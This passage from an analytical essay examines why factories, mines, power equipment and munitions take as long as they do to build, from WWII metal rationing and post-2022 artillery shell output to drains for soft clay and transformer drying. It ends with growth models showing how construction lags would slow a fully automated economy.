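Even with a lower total, the government still had to decide who should get the available metal. It had started by giving important contracts a priority rating, which factories had to follow. Officials soon gave the top rating, A-1, to almost everything, because nobody wanted the blame for delaying a weapon. They then split A-1 into ten grades and added higher ratings such as AAA. The ratings determined which orders a steel mill filled first, but they did not limit total orders to what the mill could make.

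The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium instead. Seven agencies, including the army, the navy and an office for civilian supplies, each requested metal. The War Production Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among contractors, who passed part of theirs on to subcontractors. Each order for metal carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. Cheating could lead to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

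For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of ordinary steel, but the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The board gave them about 85% of their request. The agencies passed on only 15.9 million tons to their main contractors, which suggests that they had asked for more than they needed.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the plan came too late to cause the great rise in production in 1943, which many historians have credited to it. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June and aluminium production in October. The main acceleration in output began in January 1942, and statistical tests found no general acceleration when the plan started.

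They argue that the surge of 1943 probably came from orders placed a year or more earlier, which were filled once the new factories had opened. This fits the times for rubber, ships and bombers. The cuts of November 1942 may still have helped, because they came before the plan took effect and may have stopped shortages from getting worse. But only ammunition output clearly accelerated in the months after the cuts, so there is little direct evidence that they raised production.

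The plan was also less centralised than the system before it, which had covered many more materials and let Washington decide each factory's supply. Even so, officials took eight months to make the new plan compulsory, partly because they struggled to find enough experienced staff.

### Artillery shells since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 155 mm artillery shells a month. The army later set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025. In June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) put output at 40,000 a month and reported that the army expected to reach its target only a few months late. By March 2026 output was 36,000 a month, although the army had spent $4.5 billion on shell production by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Output was about 2.6 times what it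 had been at the time of the invasion four years earlier.

A shell starts as a forged steel body, which another plant fills with explosive. It also needs a fuze, and a propelling charge to fire it from the gun. The Pentagon's inspector general blamed the shortfall mainly on the steel bodies. The table uses the inspector general's figures for each plant, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

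| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the army received in finished shells. Some of the extra bodies may have been waiting for other plants or gone elsewhere, but a shortage of another part could also explain the gap. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that propelling charges became a bottleneck because the army had to import the high-grade nitrocellulose that contains the propellant.

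The army ordered the Mesquite line in November 2022 and opened it 18 months later, in May 2024, which is an ordinary build time. Almost two years after it opened, the line had not produced any usable shell bodies. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) explains that the contractor, General Dynamics, had adapted equipment designed for an older shell because it was available sooner than new machines. The equipment could not make the newer, longer shell to the required standard, and General Dynamics is now replacing it, reportedly for $200 million.

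The army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, far more than it has shell bodies for. It now plans to get only 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from other plants that should be available by December 2028. On that schedule, the army would meet its target more than three years late.

European output has grown faster, although the figures are less reliable. According to OSW's *ASAP* (2023), EU governments agreed in March 2023 to supply Ukraine with a million shells within a year. They had delivered only about half by the deadline. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner said production had passed 2 million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). The Russian state news agency TASS (2025) quotes another commissioner as saying that the EU had started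 from 300,000, but it gives the year for that figure as 2022 in one place and 2023 in another.

If the EU made 300,000 in 2022 and 2 million in 2025, its output doubled about every 13 months. But the European Commission (2025) describes the 2 million as a target for capacity, so actual production may be lower. Adding the American figures gives combined growth of about 1.7 times a year, the same as in Epoch AI's table, but growth was much slower in the United States than in the EU.

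Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, built one of Europe's largest new shell plants at its existing site in Unterlüß. It broke ground on 12 February 2024, and Janes reports that test production began about 15 months later. At groundbreaking, the company planned to make 200,000 shells a year. Rheinmetall (2025) raised that to 350,000 but expected to make only 25,000 in 2025 and 140,000 in 2026, and to reach full capacity in 2027. Rheinmetall's *From Unterlüß to the Ukraine* (2026) announced the plant's first deliveries to Ukraine in July 2026, 29 months after groundbreaking.

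Rheinmetall has had much less success in Ukraine. GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) reports that after more than two and a half years, the company's planned plant there had not made a shell. Experience therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can build quickly in another country, especially one at war.

### What made the fast cases fast

The United States had a great deal of spare capacity before World War II. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* puts unemployment at around 17% at the end of the 1930s, with much of industry idle. Factories could meet the first orders by hiring people and using machines they already had. Unemployment is far lower today, so a comparable expansion would have to take more workers from other industries.

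The government could also divert factories from civilian production. In February 1942 car makers stopped building private cars and switched their factories to military vehicles, engines and aircraft parts. Army trucks needed the least change because factories could build them on existing civilian lines. Since 2022, by contrast, Western governments have expanded shell production without shutting down consumer industries, so weapons makers still compete with them for workers and materials.

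The US government paid for many new war plants and owned them, so manufacturers did not risk being left with empty factories when peace came. A similar risk makes today's turbine and transformer companies cautious about expanding. Alcoa, the main US aluminium producer, was slow to expand before it received such contracts, but production tripled between 1941 and 1943. The Independent Institute cites an official history's estimate that three years of spending on war plants equalled half of all investment in manufacturing plants in the previous two decades.

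Officials also accepted waste and danger they would normally have tried to avoid. Kuznets estimated that war industries in early 1943 were about 75% as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939. At Hanford in Washington State, builders finished the first large reactor in September 1944, little more than a year after starting. It made plutonium rather than electricity, so it was much simpler than a modern power plant, and it went through none of today's safety reviews. Its operators stored radioactive waste in single-walled tanks, many of which later leaked.

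Waiving rules doesn't always save time, however. The army added the Mesquite plant to an existing contract without inviting other companies to compete. Officials at the Scranton plant, which the same contractor runs, told the inspector general that they were concerned about the lack of competition and had problems with the contractor's maintenance and timeliness. A competition would have taken longer, but it might have attracted a bidder with suitable machines.

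Emergency money was least effective where production had stopped before the crisis. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine. One was the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, which the US military had not bought for 18 years. Officials ordered new Stingers within 20 days of receiving funds in May 2022, but the maker did not expect to deliver them until at least mid-2026. Parts of the guidance system were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

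Output of the Javelin anti-tank missile, whose production line had been barely active, rose by just 14% from 2022 to 2024. Output of a much more complex Patriot air-defence missile doubled over the same period, which Loidolt attributes to orders and investment made before the war. Four weapons are a small sample, but the Stinger case shows why a quickly signed contract could not make up for missing parts and workers.

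## Which delays could more intelligence, labour or money remove?

Better planning, more workers and more money could remove most of the delay in building a familiar type of plant, because the delay is mostly queues, permits, mistakes and idle time. Few physical processes take more than a few months with the fastest known method. New technology is harder to speed up, because engineers have to build and test it to find out what will go wrong.

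Delays fall into five kinds, although a single project usually suffers from several at once.

| Kind of delay | What shortens it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and deciding | More drilling, better data, a committed buyer | Better analysis, if the owner is waiting for prices to rise |
| Permission | More agency staff, complete applications, simpler rules | Faster paperwork, if the dispute is about whether to build at all |
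| Queues | More output from the supplier, fewer speculative orders | Every customer ordering sooner |
| Labour | Extra shifts, training, machines | More workers in a room that is already full |
| Physical processes | A different method or design, an earlier start | Longer hours, once the process is running |

### The speed-up formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation has a limited effect on the whole. The same is true of a construction project. If a share s of the critical path can be made k times faster, the whole project becomes

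1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. If half of the path becomes ten times faster, for example, the project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

The critical path of the 34-month plant described earlier is a 30-month wait for a transformer, followed by 4 months of installation and testing. Suppose 24 of the 30 months are queue time and 6 are design and production, so the queue is 71% of the critical path. Cutting the queue to a quarter would shorten the project only to 30 months, because permits and building take 26 months and installation and testing another 4. The formula gives 16 months, or 2.1 times faster, but it works only until another chain of jobs becomes the longest.

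The table shows what happens as the owner speeds up more of the jobs. All the times are in months.

| Case | Permits and building | Transformer | Installation and testing | Total | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 12 + 14 = 26 | 24 + 6 = 30 | 4 | 34 | 1 |
| Permits 10 times faster | 1.2 + 14 = 15.2 | 30 | 4 | 34 | 1 |
| Transformer queue 4 times shorter | 26 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 | 30 | 1.1 |
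| Both of these | 15.2 | 12 | 4 | 19.2 | 1.8 |
| Both, with building and installation twice as fast | 1.2 + 7 = 8.2 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 2.4 |
| The same, with no transformer queue | 8.2 | 6 | 2 | 10.2 | 3.3 |

An AI system that did the permit work ten times faster would save no time by itself. Combined with a shorter transformer queue, it would save almost 11 months more than the shorter queue alone. With both changes, the project would consist almost entirely of physical work, so any further savings would have to come from faster building, installation and testing.

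### The minimum times of physical processes

Some of these times follow from the laws of physics or chemistry, but most also depend on the method, the design or a safety rule.

| Process | Usual time | What sets it | Faster substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching its design strength | 28 days | Chemistry, and the standard test | Heated or fast-setting concrete, factory-made sections |
| Soft soil settling under a load | Years | How far water has to travel | Drains and extra weight, or foundations that avoid the wait |
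| Sinking a 1,000-metre mine shaft | 11 to 14 months at ordinary Canadian rates | Present methods | Larger crews, or boring machines in softer rock |
| Drying a large transformer | About a week | Heat damage to the insulation | Hot solvent, or current through the windings |
| Pressing a 600-ton ingot | 3 weeks, plus days of cooling beforehand | Heat flow in thick steel | Smaller forgings welded together |
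| Seasonal wildlife survey | 1 to 2 years | Seasons and rules | Starting early, using existing data |
| Resting a transformer before high-voltage tests | 1 to 3 days | Air bubbles in the oil | Shorter rests where experience supports them |

Builders rarely have to stop for 28 days to let concrete harden. A typical mix reaches about two-thirds of its 28-day strength in a week, which is often enough to remove the moulds and start on the next floor. Factories that cast concrete sections can heat them and lift them out the next day. Heating doesn't help with very thick foundations, which produce so much heat of their own as they harden that they may crack.

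Bird surveys have to wait for the right season, such as nesting, but regulators can change how many seasons a developer must study. US rules from 2016 generally required two years of surveys from wind developers who wanted a permit covering harm to eagles. Since 2024, wind farms in areas with few eagles have been able to use a simpler permit that doesn't require those surveys. A developer can also start counting birds before settling on a design, though the money may be wasted.

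Final tests are done partly because safety rules require them and partly because they are the only way to find hidden faults. The engineering website Your Electrical Guide recommends letting a transformer for the highest voltages stand for about 72 hours after it is filled with oil, so that air bubbles can escape or dissolve before the test, though it notes that manufacturers may choose a shorter time based on experience. Tests of a whole plant take much longer. Flamanville's reactor took a year to go from grid connection to full power.

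### How drains turn decades into months

Wet clay sinks under a heavy load as water slowly seeps out of it. If a builder puts up a factory before the ground has settled, the floor may tilt and pipes may break. The waiting time is roughly

t = T × H² / c,

where H is the longest distance the water has to travel to escape, c measures how quickly it moves through the clay, and T is about 0.56 for 80% of the settling. Because the distance is squared, halving it makes the ground settle four times as fast.

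Menaceur, Cahen and colleagues, in *Control of geotechnical behavior after surcharge installation using prefabricated vertical drains*, describe how builders used this at a gas plant in Guyana. The site had about 22 metres of very soft clay. For most of the clay, c was about 1.2 square metres a year. If water could escape from both the top and the bottom, it had to travel up to 11 metres, so 80% of the settling would have taken

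0.56 × 11² / 1.2 ≈ 56 years.

The builders pushed in more than 300,000 drains, 0.9 metres apart, and piled extra soil on top. Water then had to travel only about half a metre sideways. With the soil values the engineers worked out during construction and a typical drain width, their equations give about two months to reach the same 80%. The shorter distance makes the process more than 300 times faster, even though the same physical law applies.

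Installing the drains took longer than that, from early September 2023 to mid-March 2024. Each machine installed about 500 drains in a ten-hour shift, so 300,000 drains needed about 600 machine-shifts. The contractor started with one machine and gradually worked up to five. Ten machines working from the first day could have finished in about 60 shifts, or two months. More equipment could therefore have saved more time than any improvement in the soil's behaviour.

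The last stage of settling was due to take two months, but measurements showed that the ground might still sink slightly more than the 5 cm the most sensitive equipment could tolerate. The builders added two more layers of soil over two weeks instead of waiting longer.

Drains can save a lot of time for little money. On a highway in Minnesota, drains and extra soil cut the planned settling time from two or three years to five months, according to Geo-Institute (2024), an American engineering society. The estimated cost was $0.5 million, compared with $0.3 million for extra soil alone. The engineers could have avoided most of the settling by using lightweight fill for $0.8 million, supporting the road on columns for $1.2 million or building a bridge over the soft ground for $1.8 million.

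### Sinking a mine shaft

Shaft sinkers usually drill holes in the rock, blast it, remove the broken pieces and line the walls, then start again. CIM Magazine's *Record-breaking Ukrainian shaft sinking crew* (2008) gives 2.4 to 3 metres a day as a satisfactory rate in Canada between 1940 and 1970. In May 1969 a Ukrainian crew sank 401 metres, or about 13 metres a day. South Africans had sunk 381 metres in a month in 1962, with much larger crews than those in Europe or North America.

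These were record months, and a crew is unlikely to keep up that pace for a whole shaft, but they show that crews can exceed 3 metres a day. Crews can also get slower while their equipment improves. In Canadian mines, the average rate of horizontal tunnelling fell from 7.3 metres a day in 2001 to below 4 by 2011. Stricter safety rules and larger tunnels may explain part of the decline.

Boring machines can cut and remove rock at the same time. CIM Magazine's *Evolution of shaft sinking part seven* gives a rare comparison from a single site. At the VolgaKaliy potash mine in Russia, a machine sank one shaft 50% faster than crews sank two similar shafts by blasting. At the Nezhinsky mine in Belarus, machines averaged 2.2 metres a day through frozen ground, including the time crews spent learning to use them, and more than 5 metres a day further down.

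The first machines of this type were much slower. BHP used two prototypes at its Jansen potash mine in Canada, where work on the first shaft began in December 2012 and both shafts were finished in April 2019. For a 1,000-metre shaft, that is an average of about 0.4 metres a day. At 5 metres a day, it would have taken less than seven months. A problem with the temporary lining stopped both machines in 2014, and they later hit extremely hard rock. As of 2020, no project was using the manufacturer's hard-rock machines, which many metal mines would need.

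Labour averages 65% of the cost of a shaft, according to Resources Review's *Understanding rock behaviour under stress key to effective shaft sinking*. Larger crews are therefore expensive, and a machine that needs fewer people could be worth buying even if it is no faster.

### Drying a transformer

A new transformer's paper insulation is about 5% water, and manufacturers have to reduce this to less than 0.5%. More heat would speed up the drying, but the insulation often can't tolerate more than about 120°C. *Vapor phase transformer drying* (Steeves, 2016) describes a faster method, in which factories spray the windings with a hot, kerosene-like solvent in a vacuum. The solvent replaces the heat lost as water evaporates, so the windings can heat and dry at the same time. Steeves, whose company sells drying equipment, says this takes about 40% less time than hot air. In his sample cycle,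 the main drying stage lasted 105 hours.

Another drying method passes a low-frequency current through the transformer's windings to warm it from the inside. Rindlisbacher and von Ah (2005) report in *Cut and dry* that combining this with hot oil removed 20 litres of water a day from large transformers at customers' sites, compared with 2.5 litres for the usual on-site method. They worked for ABB, which sold the equipment.

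Faster drying would make little difference to today's buyers. Vir (2024), in *Reliable Manufacturing Process*, puts the typical production time at the American manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha at 20 to 80 days. Even 80 days is only 9% of the average 128-week wait for a power transformer. If drying took no time, a customer at the back of the queue would receive the transformer about a week sooner. The saving would be larger if the drying chamber limited the factory's output, because the whole queue would then move faster.

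Automation could help factories produce more, but progress has been uneven. ABB Review (2001) reported that an automated transformer factory in Georgia had cut production times by 90% and labour costs by half. More than 20 years later, Vir still described transformer production as custom work with a lot of manual assembly.

### Cooling and welding thick steel

Large forgings take time because heat moves slowly through thick steel. A Ukrainian steelworks allowed about 65 hours for a 415-ton ingot to solidify and cool enough to move to the press (Efimov, Ryabtsev and colleagues, *Production of 415-ton ingots for backup rolls*, 2013). Japan Steel Works pressed and reheated 600-ton ingots for reactors five times over three weeks (The Japan Times, *Maker of largest ingots has market lock*, 2008).

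Another problem is that hydrogen trapped in the steel can cause cracks. A forge can bake it out, but the hydrogen has to travel to the surface, so a forging twice as thick takes about four times as long. ABB's *Hydrogen control of large bottom-poured forging ingots at Ellwood Quality Steels* calls the time for large pieces "prohibitively long". Steelmakers therefore use a vacuum to remove most of the hydrogen while the steel is still liquid. As with the drains in Guyana, engineers avoid most of the wait by changing the conditions of the physical process.

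Manufacturers can also weld smaller forgings together. With older methods, a welder may need 70 to 90 passes to fill a thick joint, which takes weeks or months (Talamantes-Silva, 2023, *Advancing Nuclear Component Manufacturing*). An electron beam can join the whole thickness in one pass. In February 2024 the British company Sheffield Forgemasters completed four welds on a full-size vessel for a small reactor in under 24 hours, which it estimates would take a year by conventional methods (Sheffield Forgemasters' *From Months to Hours*).

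This was a real demonstration, but the year is the company's own estimate and the vessel was not for an operating reactor. A few months earlier, the company's technology director, Talamantes-Silva, had said that getting such methods accepted under the industry's codes and standards was still a challenge. Finishing the vessel sooner would shorten the whole project only if the vessel was on the critical path, which it no longer is at Hinkley Point.

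### What AI and robots have saved so far

The clearest time saving from automation is in grid connection studies. In 2025 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the US Midwest, reported that software from the company Pearl Street had reproduced in ten days a study that originally took nearly two years. The repeat was easier than the original because the engineers already had the data and didn't have to wait for developers to correct their applications or decide whether to withdraw.

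Even if the full improvement carried over to new studies, it would shorten only part of the wait. Suppose a US power plant takes five years from application to operation and the studies take 15 months of that, as they did for the first group under PJM's new rules. The studies are then a quarter of the total. If they became 70 times faster, the whole process would become

1 / (0.75 + 0.25/70) ≈ 1.3

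times faster and take about three years and nine months. That would still be a large saving for one piece of software, provided developers could get their equipment and finance sooner too.

The evidence is weaker in mineral exploration. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to decide where to drill, joined the Mingomba copper project in Zambia in 2022 and has aimed to start production in the early 2030s. That would be quick by the industry's standards, but earlier owners had already found the deposit, so the project can't show how much time AI saves in discovering one. Better predictions could reduce the number of wasted holes, but a company still has to drill to prove how much metal is there.

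AI can also draft reports, search old environmental reviews and sort public comments, and the US Energy Department has developed tools for this called PermitAI. Faster drafting doesn't shorten the public comment period or the compulsory wait before a decision, but these usually total only two and a half months of a review that takes more than two years, so there is plenty of other time to save. The official figures stop too early to show whether agencies have saved any of that time.

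Most construction robots do a single repetitive job. The power company AES claims its Maximo robot can install solar panels in as little as half the usual time. If installing panels takes four months of a one-year construction schedule, halving that would save two months, provided other crews could keep up. However, most of the five-year wait for a US solar farm comes before panel installation begins.

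Researchers have measured more carefully how much time software can save in machining large forgings. Nuclear AMRC, a British manufacturing research centre, used computer modelling to choose better paths for the cutting tool. In cutting trials, this reduced rough milling time by 41%, which could save weeks on a full-size section of a reactor vessel. The trials did not measure the effect on a finished vessel's delivery date.

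### Could better planning remove most of the delay?

Optimists can point to how much time a normal project wastes. A site that works 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128, so crews working around the clock could in principle do some jobs four times as fast. Builders in Taiwan work this way on chip factories. Avoiding mistakes like the bad welds at the Flamanville nuclear plant may save even more time. Ordering equipment early also reduces delays.

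The physical minimum is also short compared with normal construction times. A factory on soft ground might need five months for the soil to settle, one month for the foundations to harden and three months for final tests. If all the other work could be done during those nine months, the factory would open in less than a year, instead of the usual two or three. That is an ideal case, but Tesla did open its large Shanghai factory within a year.

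One counterargument is that planners can't avoid mistakes they can't foresee. Engineers in Guyana had drilled many test holes and predicted that the ground would sink about 140 cm, but measurements after they added the first layer of extra soil pointed to about 80 cm. The ground also settled more slowly than expected. With more intelligence, the engineers could have made better use of the test data, but they still had to load the clay and watch it to learn how it behaved.

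The same is true of new manufacturing methods. Sheffield Forgemasters began researching electron-beam welding in 2015 and took nine years to demonstrate it at full size, although the welding itself takes hours. Inspectors then have to learn which faults the new method produces and how to detect them. Skipping that work would save time only if nothing went wrong.

Disputes are just as hard to remove through better planning. A better engineering study would not have persuaded opponents of the Resolution mine that Oak Flat was the right place for it. Governments can overrule opponents, as they often do in wartime, but that is a political decision about who should bear the harm and doesn't require a more intelligent planner.

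Scarce machines can also delay even a well-planned expansion. In 2008 Japan Steel Works could make the central forgings for only four reactors a year, and its chief executive said competitors would need more than five years to catch up. The company was cautious about expanding because its orders had collapsed after Germany decided in 1998 to phase out nuclear power. World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants* has since listed a yearly capacity of 12 sets of vessel forgings at Japan Steel Works, about five at Doosan and a combined 11 at two Chinese companies. The shortage was temporary, but nobody could have removed it in a few months. The total of 28 sets a year is still well short of the 66 vessels a year needed to triple nuclear capacity by 2050.

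The optimists are probably right about types of plant that companies have built many times, where the site is ready and the government wants the project. Indonesia's nickel furnaces and Tesla's Shanghai factory are examples. The pessimists have the stronger argument about new reactor designs and unexplored ore deposits. More intelligence might reduce the number of experiments, and more money could pay for several at once, but each experiment still takes time, and its result may change the plan.

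## How do construction delays limit the growth of a whole economy?

Construction delays slow an economy's growth but don't stop it, because owners can start new projects before they finish earlier ones. In one detailed model of a fully automated economy, average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to only 14. The delays have a larger effect at the start, when they increase the time to first double electricity output from about two and a half years to four.

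### What a delay does to growth

Suppose that an economy has only one kind of capital, and that each unit of it produces *a* new units a year, all of which go into expansion. The construction lag, L, is the delay between committing resources to new capital and its first output. The capital that starts work today therefore depends on how large the stock was L years ago:

growth of the stock today = a × (stock L years ago).

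If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

g = a × e^(−gL).

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster an economy grows, the smaller it was when it committed the resources. The equation is easily solved by trial and error. With a = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, the growth rate is 0.594, because 0.8 × e^(−0.297) = 0.594.

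The table uses a = 0.8 and ignores wear. The last column is for an economy with no projects under way when it starts to expand.

| Construction lag | Long-run growth rate (per year) | Long-run doubling time | First doubling from a standing start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 19 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 3.3 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 6.3 years |
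| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 11.3 years |

If everything takes ten years to build, the economy still doubles every 4.3 years. Ten years ago it was a fifth of its present size. The capital it ordered that year equalled 80% of its capital stock at the time, so completing those orders now adds 16% a year to today's stock.

Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. If *a* doubled to 1.6, growth would rise by about two-thirds with a six-month lag, but by only a little over a quarter with a ten-year lag.

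Construction delays slow the first doubling most because nothing new opens until the first projects are complete. With a five-year lag, the stock stays the same for five years and doubles after 6.3 years. The next doubling takes only 2.5 years and the one after that 3.3, because when many projects open at once, owners can start many new ones. Bambi (2008) proved in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* that a growth model of this kind has a single steady growth path, which the economy approaches in waves like these.

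### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

Real economies have thousands of kinds of capital, and each industry needs the products of others. Steelworks need machines, and machine makers need steel. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry, with one column for each buyer. The aluminium column, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

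The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for another war.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which an economy described by such recipes can grow if it reinvests everything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy has 100 machines. A steel machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and a building machine turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. Growth is fastest when half the machines are of each type. The 50 steel machines then make 500 tonnes a year, exactly what the 50 building machines need to make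 50 more. The economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it doubles every 1.4 years.

If the economy starts with 90 steel machines and 10 building machines, it has plenty of steel but can initially make only 10 machines a year. It grows fastest by using the building machines to make more building machines until it has equal numbers of both types. The first doubling then takes 2.4 years, and every later one takes 1.4 years. Von Neumann's rate is therefore the maximum long-run growth rate, but it is a poor guide to the first few years in an economy with the wrong mix of industries.

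### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate for a United States in which AI and robots do all the work but every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. He combined an official table of 398 industries with data on how much capital each industry holds, how fast that capital wears out and how many hours a week its plants run.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of posts, builds the estimate in steps. The table gives his results for "emergency" utilisation, in which plants run day and night, as in a war, and stop only for things like maintenance and tool changes.

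| Assumption added | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers do all work for free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Owners pay for the robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Lags of 1 month for equipment and 6 for structures | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

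Binder's 0.59 matches the earlier table's figure for a six-month lag only by coincidence. His figure includes the extra cost of mining and fuel, and he applies a six-month lag only to structures. Without the extra cost, similar lags lower the rate from 0.79 to about 0.66.

Consumption slows growth far more than construction does. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, and Binder argues that competition between firms and countries could push them to save much more. He considers the overall result in line with earlier estimates, including one in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

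Binder assumes robots are cheap, so they add little to costs. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. A $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking for more than 100 workers. The number of workers comes from an estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

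In Binder's calculations, if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing, the growth rate before any lags falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. The economy would still grow many times faster than any does today. But Binder writes that making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would not change the growth rate significantly, and these figures show that cheap robots and computing matter more than that suggests.

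In the third part of the series, Binder lets production methods change. An automated firm doesn't need offices or payroll departments, and a fast-growing economy can use lighter equipment that wears out sooner, or return to older American methods that used more labour and less machinery. He estimates that these changes would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is much less certain than the first. For example, the limits on how much lighter each kind of equipment could be came from the AI model Claude and are not based on test data.

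Construction delays also matter more when an economy grows faster. At a growth rate of 1.5 a year, an economy would more than double during a six-month delay, so resources tied up in a half-built factory would reduce its growth far more than they do at a rate of 0.59.

### Starting from today's economy

The American economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with 6% today. His second model therefore calculates the fastest route from the present sizes of 71 industries towards that mix. Consumption can't fall below today's level, and no industry can produce more than its existing plants allow.

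Without construction lags, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity output grows the slowest of the main industries because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. Even if the economy reinvests everything above today's consumption, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double.

The table gives the results when people save at most half of the country's income.

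| Average construction lag | First doubling of electricity | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 12 months | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

A one-year lag makes the economy's first doubling take more than twice as long but adds only about eight months to the second. Binder estimates that the first doubling takes about four years and the second another two. His most plausible combinations of lags and savings give four to five years for the first. Saving more than about 70% of income barely speeds growth, because growth is then limited by how fast machinery makers, builders and metal producers can expand.

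Starting with a much smaller investment delays growth surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The difference is only seven years because the automated part of the economy grows about a hundred times larger in that time.

Building power plants at China's 2025 pace would double the US supply in less than five years, so four to five years for electricity isn't absurd. But China already had the factories and supply chains, and the US would have to build most of them during those years. Binder also checks his model's robot numbers against Denain and Rivière's forecast and finds them broadly similar.

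Binder points out that builders would still be learning to use robots in the early years, so the first lags could be longer than he assumes. But companies may already have shifted much of their investment towards automation by the time AI can do all the work. Binder found that the time to the first doubling rises roughly in proportion to the lag. If this also held for lags longer than one year, the first doubling would take about nine years with an average lag of two years.

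### Are the assumed lags realistic?

A six-month lag for structures means a construction time of about a year, because builders spend gradually and the average dollar is spent about halfway through. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory as a 168-day build, but Tesla took almost 12 months to go from groundbreaking to first deliveries. By using a six-month lag, Binder in effect assumes that every structure in the economy is built about as fast as that factory was.

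Most take longer. Large American manufacturing projects take about 28 months on average, which implies a lag of about 14 months. The longer lag matters little in the long run. In Binder's model without the extra mining costs, a one-year lag for structures and a three-month lag for equipment give a growth rate of 0.57 a year, compared with 0.66 for his shorter lags, so the doubling time rises from about 13 months to 15.

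The assumption about waiting for equipment and permits matters more. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder bases each industry's lag on how long its product takes to make, not how long buyers wait for it. He gives power transformers a lag of three months, although buyers were waiting more than two years in 2025. In his scenario for advanced AI, he also removes all the time companies spend on permits.

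| Project | Time in practice | Time for the physical work | Would more capacity remove the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | Less than a year, with design and parts | Mostly |
| Large gas turbine | Until 2031 for new customers | Perhaps 2 years | Mostly, if foundries expand too |
| US solar farm | About 5 years | 8 to 18 months | Partly, since developers also need permits and buyers |
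| Copper mine | About 16 years on average | 2 to 3 years of construction, plus drilling | No, mostly |
| Nuclear reactor in China | 5 to 7 years from first concrete | 5 to 7 years | No |

Binder reasonably leaves out the backlogs for transformers and turbines, because in an economy that has grown steadily for years, manufacturers would expect orders to rise next year and would already be building the plants to fill them. A customer might still wait a few weeks, but not several years.

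The first doubling is different, because nobody has built those plants yet. A new factory for large transformers takes three to four years to start production, so most of today's queue would last at least that long unless existing factories could add shifts. Binder's second model partly allows for this by limiting each industry to what its plants can produce. But it groups transformers with household appliances, and turbines with farm machinery, so in the model a washing-machine factory with spare capacity can help fill an order for a 500 MVA transformer.

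Mines are the hardest case because a typical mine takes roughly 13 years to go from discovery to the start of construction. At a growth rate of 0.59, an economy becomes about 2,000 times larger in that time. If this stage took as long as it does now, geologists would have to look today for the metal that the larger economy would need.

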